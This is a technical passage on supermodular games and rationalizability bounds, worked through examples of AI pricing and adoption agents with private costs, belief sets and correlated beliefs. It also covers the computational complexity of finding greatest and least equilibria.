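Suppose two AI agents each decide whether to adopt a new message format. Adopting lowers an agent's payoff by 1, but adds 3 if the other agent adopts too, for a net gain of 2. As in the stag hunt, the two equilibria are "neither adopts" and "both adopt". These are also the lowest and highest possible combinations of choices, so the removal procedure removes nothing.

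Removal can only start if some choice is bad whatever the others do. If the format were worth 1.5 to an agent that adopted alone, and still 3 if both adopted, adopting would always be better, and the bounds would collapse to "everybody adopts" after one round. In the original game, an outside observer can't exclude anything, even if each agent knows the other's objective perfectly and reasons without error.

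Some games have far more equilibria than this. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, gives the example of two team members who each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Each receives the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. Effort beyond the other member's is wasted, and each unit below it loses 1 and saves only c, so the best response is to match the other exactly. Every pair of equal efforts is therefore an equilibrium, and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

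### What lies between the ends

The outcomes inside a wide interval need not be equally plausible. In *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, Neary studies a network of six players with two actions each, which can represent agents adopting or not adopting a message format. Agent 2 deals with agents 3, 4 and 6, agent 4 also deals with agent 5, and agent 6 also deals with agent 1. Each agent wants to adopt if more than 60% of the agents it deals with have adopted.

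The bounds are again "nobody" and "everybody". But only four of the 64 possible combinations are equilibria: nobody adopts; agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 adopt; agents 1, 2, 3 and 6 adopt; or everybody adopts. The middle two can't be ranked, since each includes agents that the other leaves out.

Lattice theory guarantees that any two equilibria have a highest equilibrium below both and a lowest equilibrium above both, but it doesn't construct them. Neary's method finds the lower one by starting with the agents that adopt in both equilibria and letting them drop out, one at a time, until none of those left wants to. Here, agents 2 and 3 adopt in both. Only a third of agent 2's partners have adopted, so agent 2 drops out and agent 3 follows, leaving "nobody" as the highest equilibrium below both. Starting with the agents that adopt in either equilibrium and letting others join gives the lowest equilibrium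 above both, which here is "everybody".

An analyst who knows which agents have adopted at the start can find the lowest and highest equilibria that the agents can reach by best responding one at a time. To find the lowest, the analyst first lets agents drop out until no more want to, and then lets agents join until no more want to. Reversing the order gives the highest. If agents 2, 4 and 5 have adopted at the start, nobody adopts in the lowest equilibrium, and agents 2, 3, 4 and 5 adopt in the highest. Agents 1 and 6 therefore don't adopt in any equilibrium reachable from that start, which the ordinary bounds cannot show.

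Even these narrower bounds can include equilibria that the agents can't reach. For example, if agents 2, 4, 5 and 6 have adopted at the start, the range covers all four equilibria, but no sequence of best responses leads to the one where agents 1, 2, 3 and 6 adopt. Neary proves the results for games with two actions per player, and reports that all but one extend to games with more than two ordered actions when best responses are unique.

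Olszewski derives similar bounds for agents that all revise at once. In the team game, members who start with efforts of 0.3 and 0.7 swap efforts forever, since each copies what the other did last, but their efforts stay within the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Both sets of results assume that the agents keep best responding to each other's current choices. This assumption is stronger than the theorem needs, but it gives a tighter bound.

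### How much computation it takes

When agents choose from finite lists, each round from the top must lower at least one choice by at least one step, and no choice rises again. If there are d choice variables across all agents, each with N levels, the procedure therefore stops after at most (N − 1) × d rounds. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) note in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* that it can take this many rounds in the worst case.

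Two pricing agents that charge whole cents have 3,001 levels each, so the limit is 6,000 rounds from each end, but they need only 11. The ends are then 11.99 and 12.01 rather than 12, because the ideal response to 12.01 is 12.005, which makes 12.00 and 12.01 equally good. The bounds converge quickly because of the response slope. If the slope is never above one half, 12 rounds are enough to cut a width of 30 to less than a cent. With a slope of 0.99, the guarantee requires about 800 rounds.

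Very fine choices are a bigger obstacle than the number of agents. A thousand agents that each choose yes or no need at most a thousand rounds from each end, provided somebody can compute their best responses. A single number with 40 binary digits, by contrast, has about a trillion levels.

With choices this fine, finding the *greatest* or *least* equilibrium is a very different problem from finding *some* equilibrium. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding the greatest or least one is NP-hard, even for two agents that each choose one number. A fast general method for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

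The proof encodes a logical formula as a game between two agents. The formula has n true-or-false variables, and its possible assignments are numbered from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Each agent chooses a number from 0 to 2ⁿ. The first agent does best by matching the second agent's number. The second agent's best response to x is x if assignment x makes the formula true, and x + 1 if it doesn't. Its best response to 2ⁿ is 2ⁿ. Neither agent's best response falls when the other's number rises, so the game has complements. Both agents choosing 2ⁿ is always an equilibrium, and a lower one exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A quick way to find the least equilibrium would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether the formula can be true. The usual procedure climbs from 0 one number at a time, which is the same as trying the assignments in order.

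Finding some equilibrium of a game in which two agents each choose one number is easy by comparison. Each test takes the middle choice in the first agent's range, computes the second agent's best response to it, and then computes the first agent's best response to that. If that last response is higher than the middle choice, there is an equilibrium above the middle choice, and if it is lower, there is one below. Each test halves the range, so searching 3,001 prices takes about 12 tests.

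With more variables, the search becomes harder. Etessami and colleagues show that it is essentially the problem of finding a Tarski fixed point, a point that a never-decreasing function maps to itself. An older method by Dang, Qi and Ye nests one binary search inside another and uses about (log N)^d evaluations of the function. *The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) reduced the exponent for four variables to 2, the same as for two or three variables. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) then gave a method whose exponent grows only like the logarithm of d, though with an extra factor of 5^d. The paper also proves that the exponent must grow at least about half that fast, which rules out any method whose number of evaluations is polynomial in d and log N. For six variables, *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026)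 shows that 3 is the best possible exponent without randomisation.

These results treat the function as a black box. There is probably no polynomial-time method for finding a fixed point, even for an analyst who can inspect the agents' code. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a method would break assumptions that cryptographers rely on.

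Faster ways to find a single equilibrium are of limited help in bounding AI agents' behaviour, because an equilibrium found by binary search shows only that the upper bound is at least that high and the lower bound at least that low. It is both bounds only if there is no other equilibrium. Etessami and colleagues, citing Dang, Qi and Ye, report that deciding whether an equilibrium is unique is also hard in general. The dominant-diagonal condition avoids this problem when it holds, because an analyst can check it from the payoffs without finding any equilibrium.

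Some games can also be much easier to solve than the worst case. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the greatest equilibrium of a supermodular data-exchange game by fixing one agent's choice at a time. Its running time grows with the square of the number of agents.

An analyst can also stop early. The first k rounds eliminate everything above Hₖ, whether or not the sequence has settled, so each round gives a valid bound that later rounds can only tighten. Three rounds are enough to guarantee that the pricing agents charge between 10.5 and 14.25. In the logic-puzzle game, a million rounds would raise the lower bound by at most a million steps out of 2ⁿ, so the bound would be valid but nearly useless when n is large.

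## Writing down what each agent may believe about the others

When the two pricing agents know each other's costs, each needs only a range of possible rival prices to start ruling out prices of its own. When costs are private, the price an agent expects also depends on what it believes about its rival's cost. A rival with a cost of 4 charges 2 more than one with a cost of 0 and the same expectations. The analyst therefore has to write down what each agent might believe about the other's cost before computing any bounds.

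### Belief sets

A belief set contains every parameter belief that the analyst allows an agent to hold. Here, a parameter belief is a distribution over the rival's unit cost. The agent holds just one of these beliefs, and the analyst doesn't know which.

The smallest possible set contains a single belief, for example that the rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. Each agent knows exactly what the other believes about costs. The largest set contains every distribution over costs from 0 to 4, so each agent knows only that the other believes costs lie in that range.

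Van Sloun's pricing example uses a set between these two. An agent gives some probability to the lower half of the opponent's cost range and the rest to the upper half, spread evenly within each half. The split can be anything from all-lower to all-upper. If costs run from 0 to 4, the lowest belief is uniform between 0 and 2 and the highest is uniform between 2 and 4, so the expected cost can be anywhere from 1 to 3. The set excludes many beliefs, including near certainty that the cost is 4, although Van Sloun introduces it as a case of complete uncertainty about the opponent's cost. An analyst who knew only the range would have to let the expected cost run from 0 to 4.

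The theory requires each belief set to have a highest and a lowest member, ranked by first-order stochastic dominance. Strictly speaking, the largest set fails this requirement under van Sloun's definitions, which describe beliefs by probability densities. No density is the highest, because another always puts more probability closer to 4. Allowing agents to be certain that the cost is exactly 4 or exactly 0 solves the problem, since first-order stochastic dominance can rank these beliefs too.

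The set-up assumes that an agent's payoff depends on its own parameter and on everyone's choices, but not directly on anyone else's parameter. This suits private costs, but not a rival's private information about how many buyers are coming, since the number of buyers would affect both agents' profits.

The belief set also doesn't depend on the agent's own parameter. If two sellers rent computing power from the same supplier, a seller with a high cost has reason to think its rival's cost is high too. The analyst can still cover this case by putting the beliefs of low-cost and high-cost sellers into one set, but the bounds will usually be wider.

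### From beliefs about costs to beliefs about prices

An agent doesn't care about its rival's cost for its own sake. It cares about the price, so it also needs a choice belief, which assigns one definite choice to each possible parameter value of the opponent. Van Sloun writes β_ij(θ_j) for the choice that agent i expects from agent j if j's parameter is θ_j, and f_ij for i's parameter belief about j. Combining the two gives the composite belief, a distribution over j's choices:

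(β_ij ∘ f_ij)(c_j) = ∫ f_ij(θ_j) dθ_j, taken over all θ_j with β_ij(θ_j) = c_j

The probability of a choice is the total probability of the parameters at which the opponent would make it. Suppose an agent thinks its rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, and expects the rival to charge 12 if that cost is below 1 and 14 otherwise. The agent's composite belief is then a probability of 1/4 for a price of 12 and 3/4 for a price of 14. The expected price is 13.5, so if the agent's own cost is 2, it charges 12.75.

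With several opponents, van Sloun multiplies the separate composite beliefs together:

(β_i ∘ f_i)(c_−i) = the product of (β_ij ∘ f_ij)(c_j) over all opponents j

Here c_−i stands for the choices of everyone except i. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the opponents' choices are independent, which matters once there are three or more agents.

The first formula breaks down if every cost leads to a different price. If the agent expects a price of 10 plus half the rival's cost, each exact price has probability zero, and the formula gives zero everywhere. The chance that the price reaches a threshold is still well defined:

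P(choice ≥ c) = ∫ f_ij(θ_j) dθ_j, taken over all θ_j with β_ij(θ_j) ≥ c

In this case the chance that the price is at least 11 equals the chance that the cost is at least 2, which is one half. Van Sloun uses this version in the proof of the main theorem, and it is also needed to rank composite beliefs by dominance.

### When two higher beliefs add up to a lower one

Van Sloun points out that an agent can raise both its parameter belief and its choice belief and still end up with a lower composite belief, if its choice beliefs fall as the parameter rises. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival's cost is below 2, and expects the rival to charge 14 in that case and 10 otherwise, so the expected price is 13.6. Now suppose the agent raises its forecast by 1 at every cost, to 15 and 11, and also decides that there is a 90% chance that the cost is *above* 2. The expected price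 drops to 11.4, and an agent with a cost of 2 cuts its own price from 12.8 to 11.7.

The agent's theory of its rival is odd, but one round of elimination doesn't rule it out. After that round, a rival with no cost could still charge anything from 5 to 20, and a rival with a cost of 4 could charge anything from 7 to 22, so an agent can still expect its rival to charge more when the rival's cost is lower.

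The problem disappears if the higher of the two choice beliefs rises with the parameter. For any price threshold, if the rival would reach it at a given cost under the lower choice belief, it would also reach it at that cost under the higher one. Because the higher choice belief rises with cost, the costs at which the rival reaches the threshold under that belief are all those above some cut-off. The higher parameter belief gives costs above any cut-off at least as much probability as the lower one does, so the new composite belief dominates the old one.

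This is enough to compute bounds. The upper bound comes from the choice belief that gives each type of rival its highest remaining choice, and van Sloun proves that the highest and lowest remaining choices both rise with the parameter in every round. Agents may hold beliefs between these extremes that don't follow this pattern, but the bounds depend only on the extremes.

A composite belief can also rise when neither of its parts does. In van Sloun's example, a parameter between 0 and 1 falls into one of three bands. The first agent gives the low, middle and high bands probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and expects choices of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 in those bands. The second gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and expects choices of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. Neither agent's belief about the parameter dominates the other's, and neither agent expects higher choices in every band. But the second agent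 gives a choice of 0.8 a probability of 0.7, while the first gives it 0.1, and the second agent's composite belief dominates.

### When no belief in the set is highest

A set of beliefs doesn't always have a highest and a lowest member. For example, the analyst may think that an agent either is certain the rival's cost is 2 or thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 4. As noted earlier, dominance doesn't rank these two beliefs. The analyst can instead use the set's upper and lower envelopes. For every threshold, the upper envelope takes the highest probability of exceeding it under any belief in the set, and the lower envelope takes the lowest.

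| | Certainly 2 | 0 or 4, equally likely | Lower envelope | Upper envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cost above 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of a cost above 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average cost | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The upper envelope is itself a distribution, with the cost equally likely to be 2 or 4. The lower envelope makes it equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the analyst adds both to the belief set, the set has a highest and a lowest member. Enlarging a belief set never eliminates a choice that survived before, so bounds computed from the larger set are also valid for the original.

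The envelopes can give bounds that are much too wide. Both original beliefs have an average of 2, but the envelopes, which are beliefs that no agent holds, have averages of 1 and 3. In the pricing game, the highest and lowest remaining prices rise linearly with cost, so two beliefs with the same average lead to the same expected price. Elimination with the original set therefore leaves an agent with a cost of 2 just one price, 12, while elimination with the envelopes leaves every price from 11.5 to 12.5.

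If the set contains only a few beliefs, the analyst can avoid this problem. Van Sloun notes that raising a choice belief while keeping the parameter belief fixed always raises the composite belief. In each round, the analyst can therefore combine the rival's highest remaining choices with each parameter belief, compute the best response to each combination, and keep the highest response. This gives 12 in the example. A set of twenty beliefs requires only twenty times as many best-response calculations.

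It helps to describe large sets so that they include their own envelopes. If costs come in whole units, the analyst could limit the chance of exceeding each cost, such as 50% to 90% for a cost above 1 and 30% to 60% for a cost above 2. As long as the limits fall as the cost rises, the highest and lowest distributions they allow are members of the set, and the analyst loses nothing by using them. Limits on the average cost don't work this way, because many distributions have the same average, such as 2, and none of them dominates another.

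Another approach is to rank whole sets of beliefs. *Comparative statics with linear objectives* (Dziewulski and Quah, 2021) generalises first-order stochastic dominance to multi-prior models, in which a decision-maker considers several probability distributions at once. *Supplement to “Comparative Statics with Linear Objectives”* (Dziewulski and Quah, 2024) applies this order to choices made over time.

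An agent in van Sloun's model has one belief, which the analyst can't see, whereas a multi-prior agent has a set of beliefs. Sometimes this difference doesn't affect the bounds. Suppose a multi-prior agent sets the price that maximises its worst-case expected profit over the set. At any price above its cost, the worst case is the belief with the lowest expected rival price, so the agent charges what an agent with only that belief would charge. Its price is therefore inside the interval.

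### What the agents must know about each other's belief sets

An agent rules out a rival's price when no belief in the rival's belief set would justify it. The agent therefore has to know the rival's belief set, know that the rival knows the agent's set, and so on. The belief sets are common knowledge, even though each agent's actual belief is private.

The agents can still be wrong about each other's beliefs. One agent may be nearly sure that its rival's cost is high while thinking that the rival expects it to believe the opposite. As van Sloun notes, this can't happen when each set contains a single belief, because every agent is then right about what the others believe.

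Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, develop a more general version of this method, called Δ-rationalizability. Δ is a list of explicit restrictions on players' beliefs, and the method assumes that players know these restrictions. The procedure repeatedly removes each combination of a parameter and a strategy that no belief satisfying the restrictions can justify. The restrictions can apply to beliefs about behaviour as well as beliefs about parameters. In an auction, for example, one restriction might be that everyone is certain any bid above the lowest possible valuation has some chance of winning. Van Sloun restricts only beliefs about parameters, which is less informative but safer, because restrictions on beliefs about behaviour can contradict the assumption that players reason well. When they do, no strategy survives. Battigalli and Siniscalchi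 show that in finite games this never happens if only beliefs about parameters are restricted.

Their restrictions can also depend on a player's own parameter. In one of their examples, a planner wants to give an object to whichever of two agents values it more. The first agent values it at 2 or 3 and the second at 1 or 2. The agents know that the first values it more, but the planner doesn't. So if the second agent values the object at 2, it can be certain that the first values it at 3. The planner holds an auction with a small entry fee, which the agents pay only if both enter. After five rounds of elimination, the second agent stays out and the first gets the object for nothing. Using a single belief set for both of an agent's valuations would lose the certainties this result depends on.

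The more traditional approach, from John Harsanyi, specifies each agent's beliefs completely. A Harsanyi type fixes an agent's parameter and its beliefs about the other agents' types, and therefore its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type best responds to what the other types actually do. Vives and Van Zandt prove in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* that a game with complements has a greatest and a least Bayesian equilibrium, in which higher types make higher choices. Their result requires that an agent's gain from a higher choice rises with everyone's types, and that higher types expect the others to have higher types. It allows several choices and parameters per agent, while van Sloun allows one of each.

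Applications of Harsanyi's approach often assume a common prior, meaning that all the agents' beliefs come from one shared distribution. But Kunimoto and Yamashita (2018), in *Order on Types based on Monotone Comparative Statics*, point out that Vives and Van Zandt don't need this assumption. Agents can disagree about the odds and about each other's beliefs, but the analyst needs a full description of those disagreements.

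Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, explain how quickly descriptions of agents' beliefs about each other become complicated. If there are only two possible states of the world, a first-order belief is a single number between 0 and 1. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over the state and the other agent's number, and each further level is a distribution over everything below it. The paper also shows that for any one finite game, a finite machine can generate all the distinctions that affect which choices survive. But someone would still have to find out which of those descriptions fits a given AI agent.

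Belief sets avoid this task, and their bounds cover all the equilibria that the traditional approach could produce. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that in finite two-player games with simultaneous moves, the surviving outcomes are exactly those that occur in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with the restrictions. Van Sloun lets an agent expect only one definite price from each type of rival. With two agents, excluding uncertain forecasts doesn't affect the bounds, because any uncertain forecast of a rival's price is dominated by certainty about the highest price that rival might charge.

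### Could AI agents share a belief set?

Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe one way people might come to share restrictions on beliefs. Individuals are repeatedly drawn from large, varied populations to play the same game, and statistics about their parameters and behaviour become public. It may then be reasonable to assume that everyone's beliefs match the statistics.

An online marketplace for AI agents could create similar conditions, but it would have to publish information about costs as well as prices. If most of a seller's cost is a fee on a public price list, anyone can work out the range of that seller's costs. Otherwise the marketplace would need audits or disclosure rules. Past figures would also be little help in judging a newly released agent with different instructions.

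Each agent has to use the published figures and expect the others to use them too. The marketplace could put the same statement about costs into every agent's instructions and add that every other agent has received it. This would be about as close to common knowledge as written instructions can get. It could still fail if a seller privately told its agent that a particular rival was about to go bankrupt. The agent's belief might then be outside the set, and its own price and its rivals' expectations could each fall outside the bounds.

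Weaker restrictions on beliefs need less justification. With the largest belief set, the agents need to share only the range of possible costs. An analyst with no good grounds for a smaller set should start with the largest one and see whether the resulting interval is narrow enough to be useful.

### Three or more agents

The bounds require expected payoffs to have increasing differences in the agent's parameter and its composite belief. Checking this for every possible pair of beliefs would take forever, so van Sloun's Lemma 1 gives conditions on the payoff function u_i itself. For agent i's choice c_i, its parameter θ_i, and the choices c_j and c_l of any two different opponents, the conditions are

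∂²u_i/∂c_i∂θ_i ≥ 0, ∂²u_i/∂c_i∂c_j ≥ 0 and ∂³u_i/∂c_i∂c_j∂c_l = 0

The first two conditions are the standard tests for increasing differences. The zero third derivative means that one opponent's effect on the agent's gain from choosing a higher action doesn't depend on what another opponent does. Pricing agents with linear demand satisfy this condition because each rival's price affects sales separately. It fails for a team whose output is the product of three members' efforts, because one colleague's effort raises a member's gain from working harder by more when the other colleague also works hard. Van Sloun acknowledges that the condition may exclude settings such as public goods, and suggests looking for a weaker one.

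The lemma holds without the third condition. Van Sloun's proof uses the condition to eliminate some terms that arise from integration by parts. A proof by coupling avoids those terms.

For each opponent, we independently draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick the choices at that percentile of the old composite belief and of the new, higher one. If the number is 0.3, for example, we take the 30th percentile of both. Because the new belief dominates the old one, its choice is at least as high at every percentile. The draws therefore give one combination of opponents' choices from the old beliefs and another from the new beliefs that is at least as high for every opponent. By the first two conditions, the agent's gain from choosing higher is at least as large under the new combination. Since this is true for every set of draws, it is also true on average.

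The argument works because the draws are independent. Van Sloun likewise treats the opponents' choices as independent when multiplying the composite beliefs, so the bounds also apply to the three-person team under the paper's assumptions.

### Opponents that move together

Without independence, the third condition matters again. Suppose a task succeeds only if two partners are both active, and each is active half the time. If they are independent, the task succeeds with probability 1/4. If they are always active at the same times, it succeeds with probability 1/2, and if one is active exactly when the other isn't, it never succeeds. A third agent that gives up 3 to join and receives 10 if the task succeeds should join only if the partners are always active at the same times.

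The three cases are identical when each partner is considered separately. If the third agent received 5 for each active partner, it would expect 5 in every case, so the cases would be equivalent for it. A zero third derivative guarantees this, because the gain is then a sum of separate effects from each opponent.

With the original reward, an agent can find joining less attractive even when it believes each partner is more likely to be active. If both partners are active 60% of the time but overlap as little as possible, the task succeeds with probability 0.2, compared with 0.25 if they are independent and each active half the time. Bounds computed one opponent at a time could therefore exclude an action that a reasonable agent would take.

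Kunimoto and Yamashita use a form of stochastic dominance that deals with this problem. One joint distribution dominates another if it gives at least as high an average for every function that rises with the opponents' choices. Success at the joint task is one such function, so this order doesn't rank the 60% partners above the independent ones. Replacing a joint belief with one that dominates it can't lower the agent's average gain from choosing higher, whether or not the opponents are independent. But the analyst has to specify beliefs about all the opponents jointly.

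If partners make each other more valuable, an analyst who knows only how often each one is active should assume that their active periods overlap as much as possible for the upper bound and as little as possible for the lower bound. For example, a task that needs ten partners, each active 90% of the time, succeeds 90% of the time if they are always absent together, 35% if they are independent, and never if exactly one is absent at any time. Correlation has no effect on the bounds with the largest belief set, because the highest and lowest beliefs in that set leave no uncertainty about any opponent.

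### Agents built on the same model

Independence is doubtful when AI agents are built on the same underlying model. Two copies that receive the same input and generate their answers without randomness will give essentially the same answer. Randomness in each copy doesn't remove the problem if the agent deciding whether to join is unsure how the model behaves. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to take part 10% of the time or 90% of the time, and that each copy decides separately. Each copy then takes part with probability 1/2, but both take part with probability 0.41, the average of 0.01 and 0.81, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

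This kind of correlation is in the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't require the copies to communicate. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, quote Robert Aumann's similar point that, in games with more than two players, what one player expects from a second may depend on what it expects from a third, even if the second and third act independently. Their own solution concept keeps every choice that some correlated belief can justify, given the agent's beliefs about the world and about others' beliefs. Kunimoto and Yamashita report that in supermodular games, under certain regularity conditions, the highest and lowest of these choices are also the greatest and least Bayesian equilibria. Allowing correlated beliefs doesn't widen those bounds, but it requires the analyst to specify the agents' beliefs in full.

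Dekel and colleagues also let an agent believe that its opponent's choice is correlated with facts neither of them knows. In their example, two players each decide whether to bet on an event that both think has a 50% chance of happening. Betting costs 1, and if both bet, the loser pays the winner 3. If a player thinks its opponent's decision is unrelated to the event, it expects to lose 1 on average by betting. But if it thinks its opponent will bet exactly when the opponent is going to lose, it expects to gain 0.5 on average. Both players can think this way at once, so both may bet. Two AI agents trained on different data could each plausibly expect the other to make this mistake.

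An analyst who examines agents one at a time can also miss correlation between their signals. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, describe two players who do better by matching actions in one state of the world and by choosing different actions in another. The states are equally likely, and if neither player has any information about which one has occurred, each expects a payoff of 1/2 whatever the two of them do. With suitably correlated signals, they can coordinate correctly every time and each get 1, even though neither signal on its own reveals anything about the state.

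Morris and Ui have a more reassuring result for games with complements. When a single function captures every player's incentives and exactly one equilibrium maximizes its expected value, that equilibrium remains approximately correct under small changes to the players' beliefs, even changes that introduce hidden correlations of this kind. The result doesn't cover large differences in beliefs, so it can't replace a belief set.

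An analyst can measure the correlation between two real agents by giving both the same varied set of situations and recording how often each one takes part and how often both do. If both take part much more often than the product of their individual rates, the analyst shouldn't multiply separate beliefs about them together. The situations need to resemble those the agents will be used in, because two agents that agree on routine requests may differ on unusual ones.

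## Computing the bounds from the belief sets

Given a belief set for each agent, the analyst can look for the highest and lowest choices that any of those beliefs would justify. The search could be very large, because each forecast combines a belief about parameters with a belief about choices. Van Sloun's main theorem reduces it to two forecasts per round, one for each end of the interval.

### The theorem and its procedure

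Van Sloun makes four assumptions:

1. An agent's expected gain from a higher choice never falls when its own parameter rises, or when its composite belief about the others' choices rises in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.
2. Each combination of parameter and beliefs has exactly one best response.
3. If one pair of choice and parameter beliefs justifies a price of 11 and another pair justifies 13, some mixture of the two pairs justifies each price in between.
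4. Each belief set has a highest and a lowest member.

Under these assumptions, the choices that remain after any round for an agent with a given parameter form an interval, and neither end of the interval falls as the parameter rises. The highest remaining choice is the best response to a forecast that combines the rivals' highest remaining choices with the highest parameter belief, and the lowest is the best response to one that combines their lowest remaining choices with the lowest parameter belief.

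To apply the theorem, the analyst starts with the full range of choices for every possible parameter value of every agent. In each round, the analyst computes two best responses for each value, one to each extreme forecast, and these become the new ends of that value's range. The rounds continue until the ends have almost stopped moving. The analyst has to include every possible value because an agent's rival doesn't know the actual one and has to consider them all. If the parameter is a cost that runs from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.1, there are 41 possible values, so each agent needs 82 best responses per round.

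### Why two forecasts are enough

Let u_k(θ) be the highest choice left after k rounds to an agent with parameter θ, and let F be the highest parameter belief. The proof is by induction on k, with the hypothesis that u_k(θ) never falls as θ rises. This holds before the first round because every type of agent has the same range of choices.

Suppose the claim is true after round k − 1. In round k, no forecast an agent could hold assigns a rival more than its highest remaining choice, and F dominates every other allowed parameter belief. As we saw earlier, raising both parts of a forecast raises the composite belief as long as the higher choice belief rises with the parameter, which u_{k−1} does.

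So the forecast that combines u_{k−1} with F dominates every other forecast the agent could hold. By increasing differences, the agent's best response to it is at least as high as its best response to any other. The agent is allowed to hold this forecast, so that best response survives and is u_k(θ).

The next round also requires u_k to rise with θ. All types of an agent share one belief set, so they all make their highest choice against the same forecast. By increasing differences, raising an agent's parameter with its forecast fixed doesn't lower its best response. This completes the induction for the upper end, and the argument for the lower end is symmetric. With several opponents, the same comparison applies to each separately.

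The procedure can go wrong if the analyst orders the parameter the wrong way. Suppose each seller is described by its efficiency, defined as 4 minus its unit cost. More efficient sellers charge less, so increasing differences in the parameter fails, and the highest belief about efficiency now goes with low prices. With the belief set used below, following the procedure anyway would eventually give an agent with a cost of 2 an "upper" bound of 11.5 and a "lower" bound of 12.5. But the bounds wouldn't cross until the sixth round. After three rounds the interval would run from 10.875 to 13.875, which looks reasonable but is too narrow. Reversing the order of the parameter solves the problem.

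### The pricing agents with private costs

The two pricing agents have costs between 0 and 4 and can charge between 0 and 30. An agent with cost c that expects a rival price of r charges (10 + c + r)/2. The rival's expected cost is between 1 and 3 under the belief set from van Sloun's pricing example, which divides the weight between the lower and upper halves of the cost range.

In the first round, the highest forecast is a price of 30 whatever the rival's cost, so beliefs about costs don't matter yet. The highest price for an agent with cost c is (10 + c + 30)/2, or 20 + c/2, and the lowest is 5 + c/2. For an agent with a cost of 2, these are 21 and 6.

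Beliefs about costs start to matter in the second round. Under the highest belief, the rival's average cost is 3, so its highest expected price is 20 + 1.5 = 21.5. An agent with a cost of 2 then charges (10 + 2 + 21.5)/2 = 16.75. Under the lowest belief, the rival's average cost is 1, its lowest expected price is 5.5, and the agent charges 8.75. The table shows the results for an agent with a cost of 2.

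| Round | Lowest expected rival price | Highest expected rival price | Lowest price left | Highest price left | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 21.5 | 8.75 | 16.75 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 17.25 | 10.125 | 14.625 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.63 | 15.13 | 10.81 | 13.56 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 10.98 | 13.03 | 11.49 | 12.52 | 1.03 |
| Limit | 11 | 13 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1 |

We can find the limit directly by writing the highest price as A + c/2. The highest expected rival price is then A + 1.5, so A = (10 + A + 1.5)/2, which gives A = 11.5. The same calculation with 0.5 in place of 1.5 gives A = 10.5 for the lowest price. An agent with a cost of 2 therefore charges between 11.5 and 12.5. The cap of 30 doesn't affect the limit, because each round halves its influence.

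The interval shifts up by half a unit for each unit of cost. It runs from 10.5 to 11.5 for an agent with no cost, and from 12.5 to 13.5 for an agent with a cost of 4. An outside analyst who doesn't know the costs can therefore say only that each agent charges between 10.5 and 13.5.

An agent with a cost of 2 charges 12.5 if it thinks that the rival's cost averages 3, that the rival thinks the agent's cost averages 3, that the rival thinks the agent believes this about the rival's cost, and so on. These beliefs are consistent, although the agent must think that the rival overestimates its cost. If both agents held this highest belief, and both knew it, the only equilibrium would be for each to charge 11.5 + c/2, where c is its own cost. Each end of the interval is therefore an equilibrium of a game in which everyone is known to hold the same extreme belief, the highest for the upper end and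 the lowest for the lower end.

*Cursed Rationalizability* studies agents that overlook how others' choices depend on their private information. This mistake is harmless in the pricing game. A rival's cost affects the agent only through the rival's price, so an agent that correctly predicts the rival's average price loses nothing by ignoring how that price varies with cost.

If sales stop at zero instead of turning negative, the bounds for the early rounds may be slightly too narrow, but the limit stays the same, as it does with known costs. Whatever the agents believe about costs, removing dominated prices eventually brings all prices close to the range from 10 to 14, where both agents always make sales.

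The size of the belief set determines how much the interval can shrink. If the only allowed belief is that the rival's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, an agent with a cost of 2 charges exactly 12. If every distribution over that range is allowed, the expected cost can be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the interval is 11 to 13. So an analyst who knows nothing about the agents' beliefs beyond the range of costs can still rule out more than nine-tenths of the permitted prices.

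### A rule for the width

The widths of these three intervals are 0, 1 and 2, and they follow a rule. Suppose an agent with parameter θ has the best response g(θ) + br, where r is the rival's expected choice and b is the response slope. We can think of g(θ) as the agent's choice before it adjusts to its rival. For the pricing agents, g is 5 + c/2 and b is one half. Let D be the rival's average g under the highest parameter belief minus its average g under the lowest.

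In the limit, the highest choice is u(θ) = g(θ) + bU, where U is the average of u under the highest belief. Averaging both sides under that belief gives U = G + bU, where G is the average of g, so U = G/(1 − b). The lowest expected choice has the same form, with the average of g under the lowest belief in place of G. The two expected choices therefore differ by D/(1 − b). An agent's own choice moves by b for each unit of this difference, so

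width = bD / (1 − b)

In the main pricing example, the rival's average g is between 5.5 and 6.5, so D is 1 and the width is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1. D would be 0 if only a single belief were allowed and 2 if all beliefs were allowed.

The formula is the sum of the series bD + b²D + b³D + ..., in which each term is the width contributed by one level of belief. In the main pricing example, half of the width comes from what the agent may believe about its rival's cost, a quarter from what the agent may think the rival believes about the agent's cost, and an eighth from the next level.

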